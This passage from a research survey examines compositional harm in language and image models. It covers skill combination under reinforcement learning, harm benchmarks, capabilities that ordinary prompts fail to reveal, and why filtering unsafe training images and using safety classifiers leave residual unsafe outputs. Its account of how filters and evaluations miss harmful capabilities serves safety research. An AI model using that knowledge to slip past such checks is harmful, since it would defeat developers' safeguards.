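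Practice at combining some skills therefore carried over to skills that were never combined in the fine-tuning data. If the same holds for dangerous skills, deleting every text that combines two of them would not be enough to prevent a model from combining them, because it could learn how to combine skills by training on texts about other subjects.

### Teaching combination by reinforcement learning

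Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a reward, usually for a correct answer. Researchers disagree about whether this can teach a model to combine skills it has learned only separately. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The model then learned the combination through reinforcement learning.

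By contrast, in the mathematics tests of *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate skills often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed only one of them, but the gains almost never carried over to problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five subproblems only when earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, although the model could solve the subproblems individually without that training.

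Qu's own experiment suggests why the results differ. Qu taught three small language models two operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. The models performed each operation almost perfectly when it was the only one required. Qu then gave them 150 problems that required both operations, with 64 attempts at each, and no model solved any of them.

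After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, succeeded in 47.6% of its attempts. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs an occasional success to reward, and those few were apparently enough. When Qu first fine-tuned the models on 100 examples of combined operations, their success rates after reinforcement learning ranged from 31.1% to 97.9%. With 300 examples, the rates ranged from 86.8% to 98.9%.

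Gemma had failed 9,600 times in a row on the test problems, so even many failures do not show that a model will still be incapable after a little more training. A model may also fail a test of one part and still be able to use that part in a combination. Some of Qu's models had practised the second operation only inside 300 combined examples, and they scored at most 1% when Qu tested that operation alone. But after reinforcement learning, they solved between 17% and 40% of the combined problems.

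He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related asymmetry in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. The tasks were operations on stored data, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. Models trained on single operations often improved at those, but gained little or nothing on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. Models trained on sequences improved at the sequences and did about as well on single operations as the models trained only on those. One reason is that an early mistake in a sequence spoils every later step, so a sequence requires more reliability than a single operation. Models fine-tuned on worked solutions did well on problems the same length as those in training but poorly on longer ones, where models trained with reinforcement learning did better.

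Models trained on some combinations can often handle others they weren't trained on. In *Composition-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with two linked parts raised one model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.27% to 69.39%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models on a puzzle in which the player must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and puzzles whose solutions were structured differently. They mastered solutions that divided the work evenly sooner than long, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.

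A model can need very few examples that combine skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a significant improvement in combined reasoning from 50 examples, once a model had learned the separate skills. In Qu's experiment, 100 examples were enough for reinforcement learning to improve every model that already knew both operations. Lake and Baroni's network learned most uses of "jump" from 32 commands. A filter that removes 99% of the texts combining two skills could easily leave that many behind. However, each experiment concentrated the examples in a short course of training on a narrow task, and nobody has shown that 50 examples scattered through trillions of words would have the same effect.

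### The difficulty of proving that a combination is new

Lake and Baroni could list every command that their networks had seen, but testers of a model trained on web-scale data seldom know whether a combination was absent from that data. Developers rarely release their training data, and even a public collection is difficult to search because writers can express the same combination of ideas in many ways.

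Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how many of their combinations could have appeared in the training data. Let p_s be the average frequency of a skill, p_t the average frequency of a topic, and L the number of sentences in the training text. If skills and topics occur independently, a given combination of k skills and a topic should appear on average at most

p_s^k · p_t · L

times. When this number is well below 1, it also limits the share of combinations that appear at all.

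From a public collection of training text, they estimated that p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. So at most 7% of the combinations of five skills and a topic should appear in the text, and at most 0.1% of those with six skills. In the strictest version of the test, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the combinations with five skills and 8% of those with six. Even if it had succeeded on every combination in its training text, more than a third of its successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, must have been on new combinations.

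The argument is clever but assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs of skills. A writer who uses one rhetorical device may be more likely to use several others, which would make some combinations much more common than the formula implies. GPT-4's training data may also have differed from the public collection.

The calculation can't show that a small combination is new to a model. For two skills and a topic, the same formula allows up to about 23,000 appearances on average. Benchmarks of compositional harm usually test pairs, so a model that produces a harmful pair may be repeating something from its training data.

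### Benchmarks of compositional harm

In *TwoHamsters*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) turned their definition of compositional harm and their 51 pairs of concepts into a benchmark of about 17,500 prompts for image generators. They took ten categories of risk, such as hate, harassment and self-harm, from the content policies of commercial image services. They asked language models to suggest pairs from the viewpoints of people with different backgrounds, and experts then selected the pairs that fitted the definition.

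An automatic judge records a violation only if a picture is unsafe and shows both concepts. Its scores correlated well with human risk ratings for pictures from the benchmark (0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but less well for pictures from another collection (0.49).

The ten generators differed widely in how often they avoided a violation. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early model, avoided one on 40.9% of the prompts, while the newer FLUX.1 did so on only 0.48%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models become more vulnerable as they get better at following instructions. The older models' higher scores may not reflect any safeguard, because an image that lacks one of the two concepts also counts as avoiding a violation.

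Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each generator could draw a single concept. Stable Diffusion 3.5 did so 98.05% of the time. If it drew each concept in a pair with the same reliability, independently of the other, it would miss at least one in 1 − 0.9805², or 3.9%, of its pictures. It avoided a violation for 3.45% of the prompts. By the same rough calculation, CogView4 would miss a concept in 3.2% of its pictures and Janus-Pro in 17.4%. They avoided violations for 3.28% and 19.01% of the prompts. These three models avoided violations about as often as they would if they had no safeguard against the pairs and only made occasional drawing errors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided about twice as many violations as the calculation predicts, perhaps because it had more trouble drawing two concepts together than drawing each one alone.

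Existing safety filters missed many of the unsafe pictures in the test. The standard filter for Stable Diffusion caught none, and LLaVA-Guard, a more capable model trained to judge safety, caught 41.06%. A filter that reads only the prompt caught 81.52%, but this figure doesn't measure how many harmless prompts it would also block. The benchmark's own judge, which was trained on similar examples, caught 99.49%. Zhang and colleagues infer that the other filters lacked suitable training examples rather than the capacity to learn from them. They don't recommend their judge as a general filter because it covers only the benchmark's concepts.

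They also tested nine ways of suppressing a concept in a finished model, using four of the pairs. The highest defence rate on any pair was 74.18%, but the same method reached only 14.43% to 36.94% on the other three. Several of the more effective methods also made the model worse at drawing the harmless concepts individually.

*TwoHamsters* could include a pair only if a language model or a person thought of it and the experts recognised the harm. Asking for suggestions from many viewpoints makes the list more varied, but even a perfect score would give no assurance about combinations outside the list.

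Researchers can also start from ordinary material instead of a list of known harms. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) had a model select 700 photographs from COCO, a public collection of well over 100,000 pictures of everyday scenes. For each photograph, they generated one harmless request and one that is harmful only when combined with the photograph.

Dividing 700 by the size of the collection gives well under 1%, but this fraction depends on how many examples the researchers wanted, what instructions they gave the model and which dangers the model could recognise. It therefore does not measure the share of ordinary photographs that can contribute to compositional harm. A photograph that the model did not select might be harmful with a different request. The fraction also does not measure how often harm occurs in use, because the harmful requests were written for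 the benchmark. To estimate a base rate, researchers would need a random sample of the pictures and requests that people submit together, and a reliable judgement of whether each pair is harmful.

Fine-tuning one model on the 700 selected photographs, with both kinds of request, raised its rate of safe answers on a separate benchmark of compositional harm from 26.3% to 69.5%. A much more complex training procedure had achieved 61.1%. But Lee and colleagues also found that models with good scores could have fragile safeguards, so a safe answer does not show that the harmful capability is gone.

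## Experiments that track combination during training

Most benchmarks test finished models, but developers also need to know when during training a model becomes able to combine concepts, because testing too early would miss the ability. Researchers study this by saving copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and testing each one on combinations they left out of the training data. They mostly use small models and artificial data so they know exactly which combinations are new.

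### The concept-graph experiment

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) started this line of research in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, where they trained a small image generator on 5,000 tiny pictures. Each picture showed a single object that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight possible combinations. The researchers requested each combination with a short numerical code instead of a caption, so a misunderstanding of language could not explain a failure.

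They defined the concept distance between two combinations as the number of attributes that differ. A large red circle is at distance 1 from a large blue circle and at distance 3 from a small blue triangle. A concept graph has a point for each combination and a line between any two at distance 1, so three attributes with two values each form a cube. Concept distance is a rough measure because it treats a change of colour and a change of shape as equally large.

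The training pictures showed large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one attribute: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Among the combinations missing from training, small red triangles, large blue triangles and small blue circles each differ from the nearest training combination in one attribute, while small blue triangles differ in two.

After each epoch, or pass through the training data, the model drew 50 pictures of each combination, and automatic classifiers judged their shape, colour and size. By epoch 4 the shapes and sizes were roughly right. The colour stayed mostly red, the colour of most training pictures, until about epoch 10. Around epoch 20 the model began to use blue correctly in combinations one step from the training data, and around epoch 40 it suddenly became able to draw small blue triangles. When the researchers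 added background colour as a fourth attribute, new combinations again appeared in order of their distance from the training data. Leaving half of the combinations out of the training data therefore only delayed the model's ability to draw them.

### Why the ability seems to appear suddenly

A picture of a small blue triangle is correct only if its shape, colour and size are all correct. Okawa and colleagues therefore multiplied the three accuracies. The product stayed low until the model had mastered colour, the last of the three, and then jumped. An additive score, which averages the accuracies, rose smoothly over the same period, so it showed the earlier progress that the product missed but not the jump. It would give a small red triangle two thirds of the marks, even though the requested triangle was blue.

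A simple formula shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Suppose a combination requires n separate abilities, and at each training step the model has a probability p of learning any ability it still lacks. The probability that it has not learned a given ability after t steps is (1 − p)^t, so the probability that it has is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If the abilities are independent and the model never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all n is

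P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.05, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Training steps | One ability | Combination of four abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Between steps 20 and 60, the probability for a single ability rises by about half, from 0.64 to 0.95, while the probability for the combination rises almost fivefold. At step 10, a tester would probably see no sign of the combination, even though the model has already made good progress in learning the separate abilities. The average of the four separate probabilities equals the probability for a single ability, so it doesn't show this difference.

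Solving the formula for t gives the time at which P reaches a chosen level P*:

t* = log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

With p = 0.05, reaching a 90% probability takes 45 steps for one ability, 58 for two, 72 for four and 85 for eight. Doubling the number of abilities therefore adds only 13 or 14 steps. If large models behaved like this, complicated combinations would follow soon after simple ones, and Okawa and colleagues expect an "explosion of capabilities" once a model has learned enough separate abilities.

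The formula is easy to use because it assumes independence, but this assumption can make its forecasts badly wrong. At step 20, two independent abilities are both present with probability 0.41. If learning one tended to exclude the other, the probability could be as low as 0.28. If the model always learned them together, it would be 0.64, and a developer who relied on the formula might start testing too late. The formula also gives every ability the same p, but colour lagged well behind shape and size in the experiment. When one ability is much slower than the others, its progress largely determines when the combination appears.

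### How rare a concept has to be

Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of training pictures for one combination at a time, from 0 to 300. When they varied large blue circles, the only blue objects in the training data, about 10 pictures were enough for the model to learn to change colours. When they varied large red triangles, the only triangles, the model learned to change shapes only once the number of pictures passed a threshold. In both cases, the model needed more examples to produce new combinations than to produce those in the training data.

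They inferred that a filter might not have to be perfect. If it left too few examples of a harmful concept to reach the threshold, the model might never learn to produce that concept. This is encouraging for developers who want to remove a concept entirely, and researchers have since tested that approach at full scale by training image models on filtered pictures. Filtering protects much less against compositional harm, where both concepts are harmless and usually common. Deleting every picture that shows them together still leaves each one far above any such threshold, and the model in this experiment learned to draw all four of the combinations it had never seen.

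It is also unclear how to convert the threshold to another dataset. Ten pictures make up 0.2% of a dataset of 5,000. In Friedrich and colleagues' collection of 7.94 million images, the threshold would be about 16,000 pictures if the share matters, but still 10 if the absolute number does.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found similar thresholds in language models. They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. At 20%, even seeing each biography about 3,000 times did not help. Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and reduces its overall error most by using it on the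 text that offers the largest improvement, which below the threshold is the web text.

This explanation implies that larger models can learn rarer facts. If M is a model's capacity, which grows with its size, and α describes how quickly its error on web text falls as M increases, then the threshold frequency for a fact should follow

f ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.152, close to the 1.283 that their theory predicted. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger would have a threshold about 14 times lower. A filter that keeps a small model below the threshold could therefore fail with a larger model trained on the same data. Gu and colleagues found the same trend in three families of public language models, using visits to Wikipedia articles as a rough measure of how common facts are. These experiments tested whether models learned single facts and, in one case,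 a simple calculation, so they show when the parts become available but not when a model will combine them.

*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) defines an imitation threshold for image generators as the smallest number of training images a model needs to produce a recognisable version of a concept, such as a person's face or an artist's style. Training a large model many times with different numbers of images would take too much compute, so the paper sorts many concepts by how often they appear in an existing model's training data and looks for the point at which imitation improves sharply. This comparison works best if the concepts are about equally hard to learn. Colour and shape were not equally hard for Okawa and colleagues' model to learn, so a threshold for faces may be a poor guide to thresholds for other kinds of concept.

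Rarity may also matter less than the complexity of the scene. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on pictures of up to ten objects. With two-object scenes, the models got colours and positions right more than 90% of the time, even when some values were much rarer than others. With 10,000 training pictures, adding more objects reduced accuracy more than making concepts rare did.

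### Examples that mislead the model

The position of the training combinations in the concept graph also matters. In another experiment by Okawa and colleagues, every attribute value appeared in the training data, but small objects appeared only as blue triangles, a combination at least two steps from every other training combination. When the researchers requested small circles, the model drew small triangles, apparently because it had learned "small" and "triangle" as a single concept.

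The image generator failed even though, under an additive rule like the one for the tile prices, the four training combinations determine the other four. The generator did not learn such a rule, so a set of training combinations that is enough for addition may not be enough for a neural network.

Fine-tuning did not solve the problem either. After the researchers added large blue triangles to the training data, the model still could not change an object's size correctly. When they added one of the missing kinds of small circle instead, the new examples overwrote what the model had learned about other combinations. But in Rydel's linear networks, one additional fact enabled many inferences. Whether a few new examples make a combination possible evidently depends on the network and what it has already learned, so it is hard to say how much further training it would take to undo a filter.

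Okawa and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 15,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes. The results only partly followed the concept graph. Accuracy generally rose first for combinations one step from the training data and later for the combination two steps away, but the model learned one of the new combinations before it had mastered those in the training data. The researchers attribute this to the data containing more women than men. The model also took longer to learn to generate men, especially in combinations further from the training data.

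Measurement was less reliable in this experiment because the classifiers were right 96% of the time about gender, 86% about smiling and 95% about hair colour. If their errors were independent, even a perfect generator would be scored as getting all three right only about 78% of the time. Limited training time also kept some combinations from reaching full accuracy.

Okawa and colleagues compare their small model to the mice and fruit flies that biologists study before humans, and warn against applying its results directly to large generative models. The experiment can help researchers decide what to measure in a large model, such as the frequency of concepts and the distance between combinations, but its epoch numbers and thresholds have no direct equivalent there.

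### Capabilities that ordinary prompts do not show

In the concept-graph experiment, a model appeared to gain an ability when it began to produce the requested pictures. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on that experiment, asked in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* whether the model might have gained the ability earlier. They trained image generators on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested them on small blue circles.

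They plotted each checkpoint in what they call concept space, with accuracy for colour on one axis and accuracy for size on the other. The model's path depended on the strength of each concept's signal, meaning how much the picture changes when the concept changes. If the two sizes differed greatly but the colours were similar, the model at first drew small red circles when asked for small blue ones, reproducing the training combination that matched the stronger concept. Later the path turned sharply towards the correct combination, while the pictures were still wrong.

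Park and colleagues suspected that the model had already gained the capability at this turn. They tested checkpoints from five training runs in three ways: using ordinary prompts, changing the model's internal representations, and exaggerating the requested colour in the input. With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. With either of the other methods, every run produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. Ordinary prompts alone would therefore have revealed the capability about 2,000 steps late in some runs and not at all in others.

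The interventions seem to have revealed an ability the model already had instead of supplying it, because they did not work at earlier checkpoints and two quite different methods began to work at about the same time. Park and colleagues also took a fully trained model's request-processing component and inserted it into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary prompts then succeeded from about the same step as the interventions. This suggests that the model first learned to combine colour and size, and only later learned to connect ordinary requests with that ability.

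The delay can be much longer with photographs. In one test, the training data contained no women wearing hats. Changing the model's internal representations produced such images from about 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still did not produce them after 2 million.

Incomplete labels also widened the gap between what a model could do and what ordinary prompts showed. When Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from the labels of some red triangles, models took longer to learn to draw blue triangles, which were absent from the training data. With the word missing from half of those labels, ordinary prompts failed in three of five runs even after 2,000 steps, but exaggerating the colour in the input brought out the capability after about 1,000 steps. Capability evaluations that use only simple prompts could therefore make a model trained on poorly labelled data appear safer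 than it is.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they studied simple concepts and mostly artificial pictures, whereas real concepts often form hierarchies or describe relations between things. They hypothesize that generative models in general have hidden capabilities of this kind.

### Progress that reverses

The toy formula assumes that a model never forgets an ability and that learning one concept does not affect another. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, examined both assumptions with a simpler mathematical task. Each concept has its own direction in space, and a network trained on examples along the separate directions has to handle a point that combines them. In a network with one layer, the progress on concept k after training time t is approximately

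1 − e^(−a_k t), where a_k = σ_k² + μ_k²/s.

Here μ_k is the strength of concept k's signal, σ_k measures how varied its examples are, and s is the number of concepts. The model learns concepts with stronger signals or more varied examples faster, and it learns each concept independently of the others, much as in the toy formula.

In networks with more layers, the concepts interfere with one another. The output may move towards the correct new combination, turn back towards a familiar training example, and then approach the combination again. Yang and colleagues observed the same reversal in an image generator learning to draw small blue circles. If a model's accuracy on a harmful combination fell between two checkpoints, its developer could not rule out that further training would raise it again.

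Forgetting also occurred in other experiments. Jeong and colleagues found that image generators trained on too few pictures first got better at drawing the requested number of objects and then got worse, even as their training error kept falling. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3, a much larger public model, also reduced its accuracy at counting. In Rydel's experiment on joining two maps, adding the linking fact made networks lose at least one of the 24 original facts in 468 of 600 cases, though all but one of these networks later recovered. The toy formula rules out such losses, so it cannot predict how long a capability will last or whether it will return.

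### Known parts that do not combine

A more serious problem for the formula is that a model may learn every part perfectly and still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this in an eight-layer language model trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model learned, for example, that A leads to B and that B leads to C, and then had to answer in a single step where the route from A ends. The researchers taught it every fact but used only some of them in practice questions that required two facts.

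The model eventually answered new questions correctly if the second fact had appeared in practice questions, even if the first had not. If the model had learned the second fact only as a separate statement, its accuracy stayed near chance throughout training. The formula predicts success even in this second case, because P = 1 whenever the probability of each separate ability is 1.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to the order in which the model uses its layers. The lower layers find B, and the upper layers must then use B to find C. But when the model learns the second fact by itself, the lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass it on, not to look up the fact. A modified model that reused the same layers for both steps answered all types of question, including those the original could not. Changing a model's design may therefore allow it to combine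 known facts that it previously could not, even if the training data stay the same.

Jeong and colleagues trained image generators on pairs of attributes with ten values each, such as the colours of a sphere and a cube, and left out between 0 and 80 of the 100 pairs. Accuracy on the missing pairs fell as more were left out, and larger training sets only partly compensated. Colours were the easiest to recombine, followed by numbers of objects and then positions. When they used everyday objects and left out some pairs, the models often drew only one of the two objects requested.

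Jeong and colleagues argue that the earlier successes depended on unusually good coverage, because those experiments showed single objects whose colours and sizes could vary continuously. Such data contain many intermediate cases that help a model infer the missing combinations. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) supports the earlier finding that image generators can succeed on simple data. It describes a model trained on 10,000 pictures of coloured shapes that reached 99% accuracy on new combinations. But leaving out the descriptions of some pictures during training, a common practice, severely reduced this ability. So the outcome can depend on the training method as well as on which combinations the data contain.

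Jeong and colleagues' main models had only about 90 million parameters and learned from at most 100,000 pictures. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about large generators such as FLUX.1, which drew the harmful pair for almost every prompt in *TwoHamsters*.

### How much the timing varies

The number of training steps a model needs to learn a combination may not follow concept distance. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model had to predict the result of two to five transformations after seeing each individual transformation in the prompt. The model first learned to choose only among the objects in the prompt, then among those it could reach in the given number of transformations, and finally to pick the correct one. These stages came at similar times whether the task required two transformations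 or five, whereas under the toy formula the longer sequences should have taken longer to learn. The earlier stages could still give a developer some warning, because the model narrows down the possible answers before it can reliably choose the right one.

Chance also affects when a model acquires an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined five sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints. For each size, it compared ten versions that had started training with different random weights. One test required the model to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but every version of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely among models of the same size. Each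 model that learned it did so abruptly.

The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. To continue the sequence, a model needed one attention pattern focused on the preceding item and another that copied what had followed that item earlier. This is consistent with the idea that a capability appears only once all its parts are present. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the last checkpoint before the jump, that earlier model could do the task too.

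Baherwani and colleagues' results partly conflict with the hypothesis of Park and colleagues that hidden capabilities arise at a consistent time whatever the starting weights. The disagreement may come from the test used, since Baherwani and colleagues timed when capabilities appeared in ordinary outputs, which also varied between runs in Park and colleagues' experiment. Copying in the missing attention patterns succeeded, but it changes the model, so it does not show that the capability was already present. Because timing varies between runs, a forecast based on several small training runs can give a range of likely times for a capability to appear, but developers of the largest models rarely repeat a full training run to see where in that range their own model falls.

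## Image models trained with unsafe pictures removed

Commercial developers run automatic classifiers over millions of training pictures and delete those flagged as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much this helps by training the same image generator on seven collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures. When they removed every flagged picture, a classifier still judged 16.6% of the model's outputs in their test unsafe. This share is the residual unsafe rate. One possible explanation is that the model combines what it learned from safe pictures into unsafe ones, which would be a case of compositional harm.

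Friedrich and colleagues gave the same prompts to 17 image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and the share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points per year. This trend prompted the experiment, but it doesn't show whether training data are responsible. The models differ in design, their developers rarely disclose the data, and newer models may score worse because they draw more realistically. The researchers had to train their own models to isolate the effect of the data.

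### One model and seven training sets

The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a classifier covering nine categories of harm such as violence, nudity, hate and self-harm, flagged about 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. They then removed the flagged pictures, added duplicates of them, or drew smaller samples from the collection. Every model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained for 100,000 steps.

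Each finished model drew 10,000 pictures. A thousand of the prompts were harmless, and the other 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they were likely to bring out unsafe pictures. LlavaGuard judged the results:

| Training pictures | Share unsafe | Number unsafe | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 (with duplicates) | 25.5% |
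| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 (with duplicates) | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Unsafe outputs became more common as the share of unsafe training pictures grew, but the increase slowed. Going from 0% to 1.2% added about 4 percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. Friedrich and colleagues summarise the pattern with the curve

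q(p) = q₀ + Δ · pⁿ / (hⁿ + pⁿ),

where p is the share of unsafe training pictures and q is the share of unsafe outputs. The other symbols are the residual unsafe rate q₀, the largest possible increase Δ, the share h that produces half of that increase, and the steepness n. The best fit has q₀ = 16.6%, Δ = 10.6 percentage points, h = 1.2% and n = 1.16. On this estimate, unsafe outputs would level off at about 27%, and the unfiltered collection would already cause half of the possible increase. But the curve has four adjustable numbers and the experiment covered only four different shares, so a good fit is weak evidence that the curve would hold for other shares.

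The increase came entirely from adversarial prompts. On harmless prompts, between 0.5% and 1.5% of each model's pictures were classified as unsafe, with no trend, and Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to classifier errors. A developer testing only ordinary requests would have found no difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. On adversarial prompts, the rate was 18.3% for the filtered model and 22.8% for the model trained on the original collection, so filtering prevented about a fifth of the unsafe pictures. Nine tenths of the test prompts were adversarial, so the overall rates don't estimate how often ordinary users would see an unsafe picture.

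Filtering barely changed standard measures of picture quality, the match between picture and caption, and likely human preference. Other classifiers ranked the large models trained on 0%, 1.2% and 5% unsafe pictures in the same order as LlavaGuard did, but their estimates of the filtered model's unsafe rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. The residual unsafe rate therefore depends on the prompts and the classifier as well as the model, so comparing it across studies makes little sense unless they use the same prompts and classifier.

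### Share or number of unsafe pictures

Okawa and colleagues' work on rare concepts left open whether a filter must reduce the share of unwanted pictures or their absolute number. Friedrich and colleagues' results suggest that the share matters more. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures in the training collection, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the collection held 7.94 million pictures and 26.2% when it held 1 million. When the collection shrank by the same amount but the unsafe share stayed at 1.2%, the rate rose only to 21.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. At that share, the rate was higher with 100,000 pictures, perhaps because such a small collection lacks variety.

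Repetition complicates this comparison. Every model processed 25.6 million pictures during training, counting repeats, in steps of 256. It saw each picture about three times if the collection was large and about 26 times if it contained 1 million. Because the amount of training was fixed, a larger share of unsafe pictures always meant more encounters with them. To separate the effect of the share from that of the number of encounters, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model on data with 0.6% unsafe pictures and then doubled the length of its training. The rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share added 1.6 percentage points. This was a single training run, but it suggests that a filter can leave more unsafe pictures in a larger collection without making the model less safe, provided that their share stays the same.

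A category's share of the flagged pictures did not predict how much unsafe outputs in that category rose when training included all the flagged pictures. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the flagged pictures, but these outputs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Nudity made up 27.9%, and outputs showing it rose by 1.8 points. Across the seven models, outputs with sexual content and nudity followed the share of unsafe training pictures most closely, while those with hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship with it.

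Friedrich and colleagues suggest that filtering works best where the model has to learn what something looks like, and less well where the harm depends on how people interpret a scene. If so, it would help least with cases like the portrait and its demeaning caption. But the experiment tested this only weakly, because just 3.2% of the flagged pictures concerned hate and 0.2% self-harm. The whole collection therefore had about 200 different pictures of self-harm, and the training sets with larger shares of flagged pictures repeated the same ones.

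### Did the filter miss unsafe pictures?

The simplest explanation for the remaining unsafe outputs is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe pictures and the model learned from them. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by running three more classifiers over the training data and keeping only pictures that all four labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the filtered collection. A new model was trained on the remaining 6.69 million pictures, and 13.6% of its outputs were still unsafe.

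The classifiers' votes also suggest that overlooked unsafe pictures can explain only part of the rate. Of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed, 1.0% were flagged by at least two of the three additional classifiers. In the main experiment, a 1.2% share of unsafe pictures raised the rate by about 4 percentage points, so an overlooked 1.0% might explain a few points of the original 16.6% but not most of it.

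The fall from 16.6% to 13.6% may not be due to the stricter filter. When Friedrich and colleagues retrained the filtered model with different random starting points and generated several sets of pictures from each version, the rate of unsafe outputs ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, with an average of 17.7%. In a separate replication, two versions agreed to within 0.4 points, so the usual size of the random variation is unclear. The difference between filters was also smaller in a comparison of two collections of 769,000 pictures each, with 13.8% unsafe outputs after the four-classifier filter and 15.3% after the ordinary one. The evidence that filtering itself reduces unsafe outputs is stronger. Models trained on the original collection averaged 21.8% over the same kind of repetition, compared with 17.7% for the filtered model, and the uncertainty ranges around these averages did not overlap.

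Using four classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes, and all four may be weak on compositional harm. Versions of LLaVA-Guard and the standard Stable Diffusion filter, two of the four, missed most or all of the unsafe combinations in the *TwoHamsters* benchmark. Pictures that are harmful only because of how their parts relate could therefore have passed all four classifiers and remained in the supposedly safe data. The same weakness would also affect how outputs were scored, so the residual unsafe rate may understate how often the models produced compositional harm.

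### Do synthetic pictures or the text encoder explain it?

Another possible explanation is that the training pictures were synthetic. They came from generators trained on other data and might have unusual features that encourage unsafe outputs. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on 1.49 million real photographs from the web, again removing everything that LlavaGuard flagged. Its residual unsafe rate was 23.1%, compared with 16.6% for the model trained on synthetic pictures.

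There were fewer photographs, but the size of the collection alone is unlikely to explain the increase, since the model trained on 769,000 synthetic pictures reached only 15.3%. The result shows that the problem also occurs with photographs, but it does not explain the higher rate. The photographs might contain more unsafe material that the classifier misses, or they might teach the model to draw more realistically, which would make its unsafe pictures easier to recognise.

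Part of the residual unsafe rate more likely comes from the text encoder, which filtering the pictures does not change. Friedrich and colleagues replaced the original encoder with CLIP, an existing encoder trained on pictures and captions, and with SafeCLIP, a version modified to weaken CLIP's unsafe associations. With filtered pictures, the rate was 16.6% for the original encoder, 14.7% for CLIP and 9.6% for SafeCLIP.

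CLIP and SafeCLIP have the same design, so comparing them gives the better estimate of what safety training achieved. Safety training reduced the rate by 5.1 percentage points, or about a third, which is more than filtering the pictures did. Using both measures gave a lower rate than SafeCLIP with unfiltered pictures, which gave 13.0%.

To look for the encoder's contribution more directly, Friedrich and colleagues then compared the average numbers that the original encoder assigned to 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones, and treated the difference as an "unsafe direction". Removing this direction from the encoded prompts changed the share of unsafe outputs from 15.6% to 16.8%, while removing a random direction changed it to 15.4%. These differences are all within the margin of error, so the encoder does not seem to carry unsafe meaning along one simple direction. It could still do so in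 a more complicated way. SafeCLIP itself may also retain some unsafe associations, and nobody has tested an encoder known to have none.

### An argument by elimination

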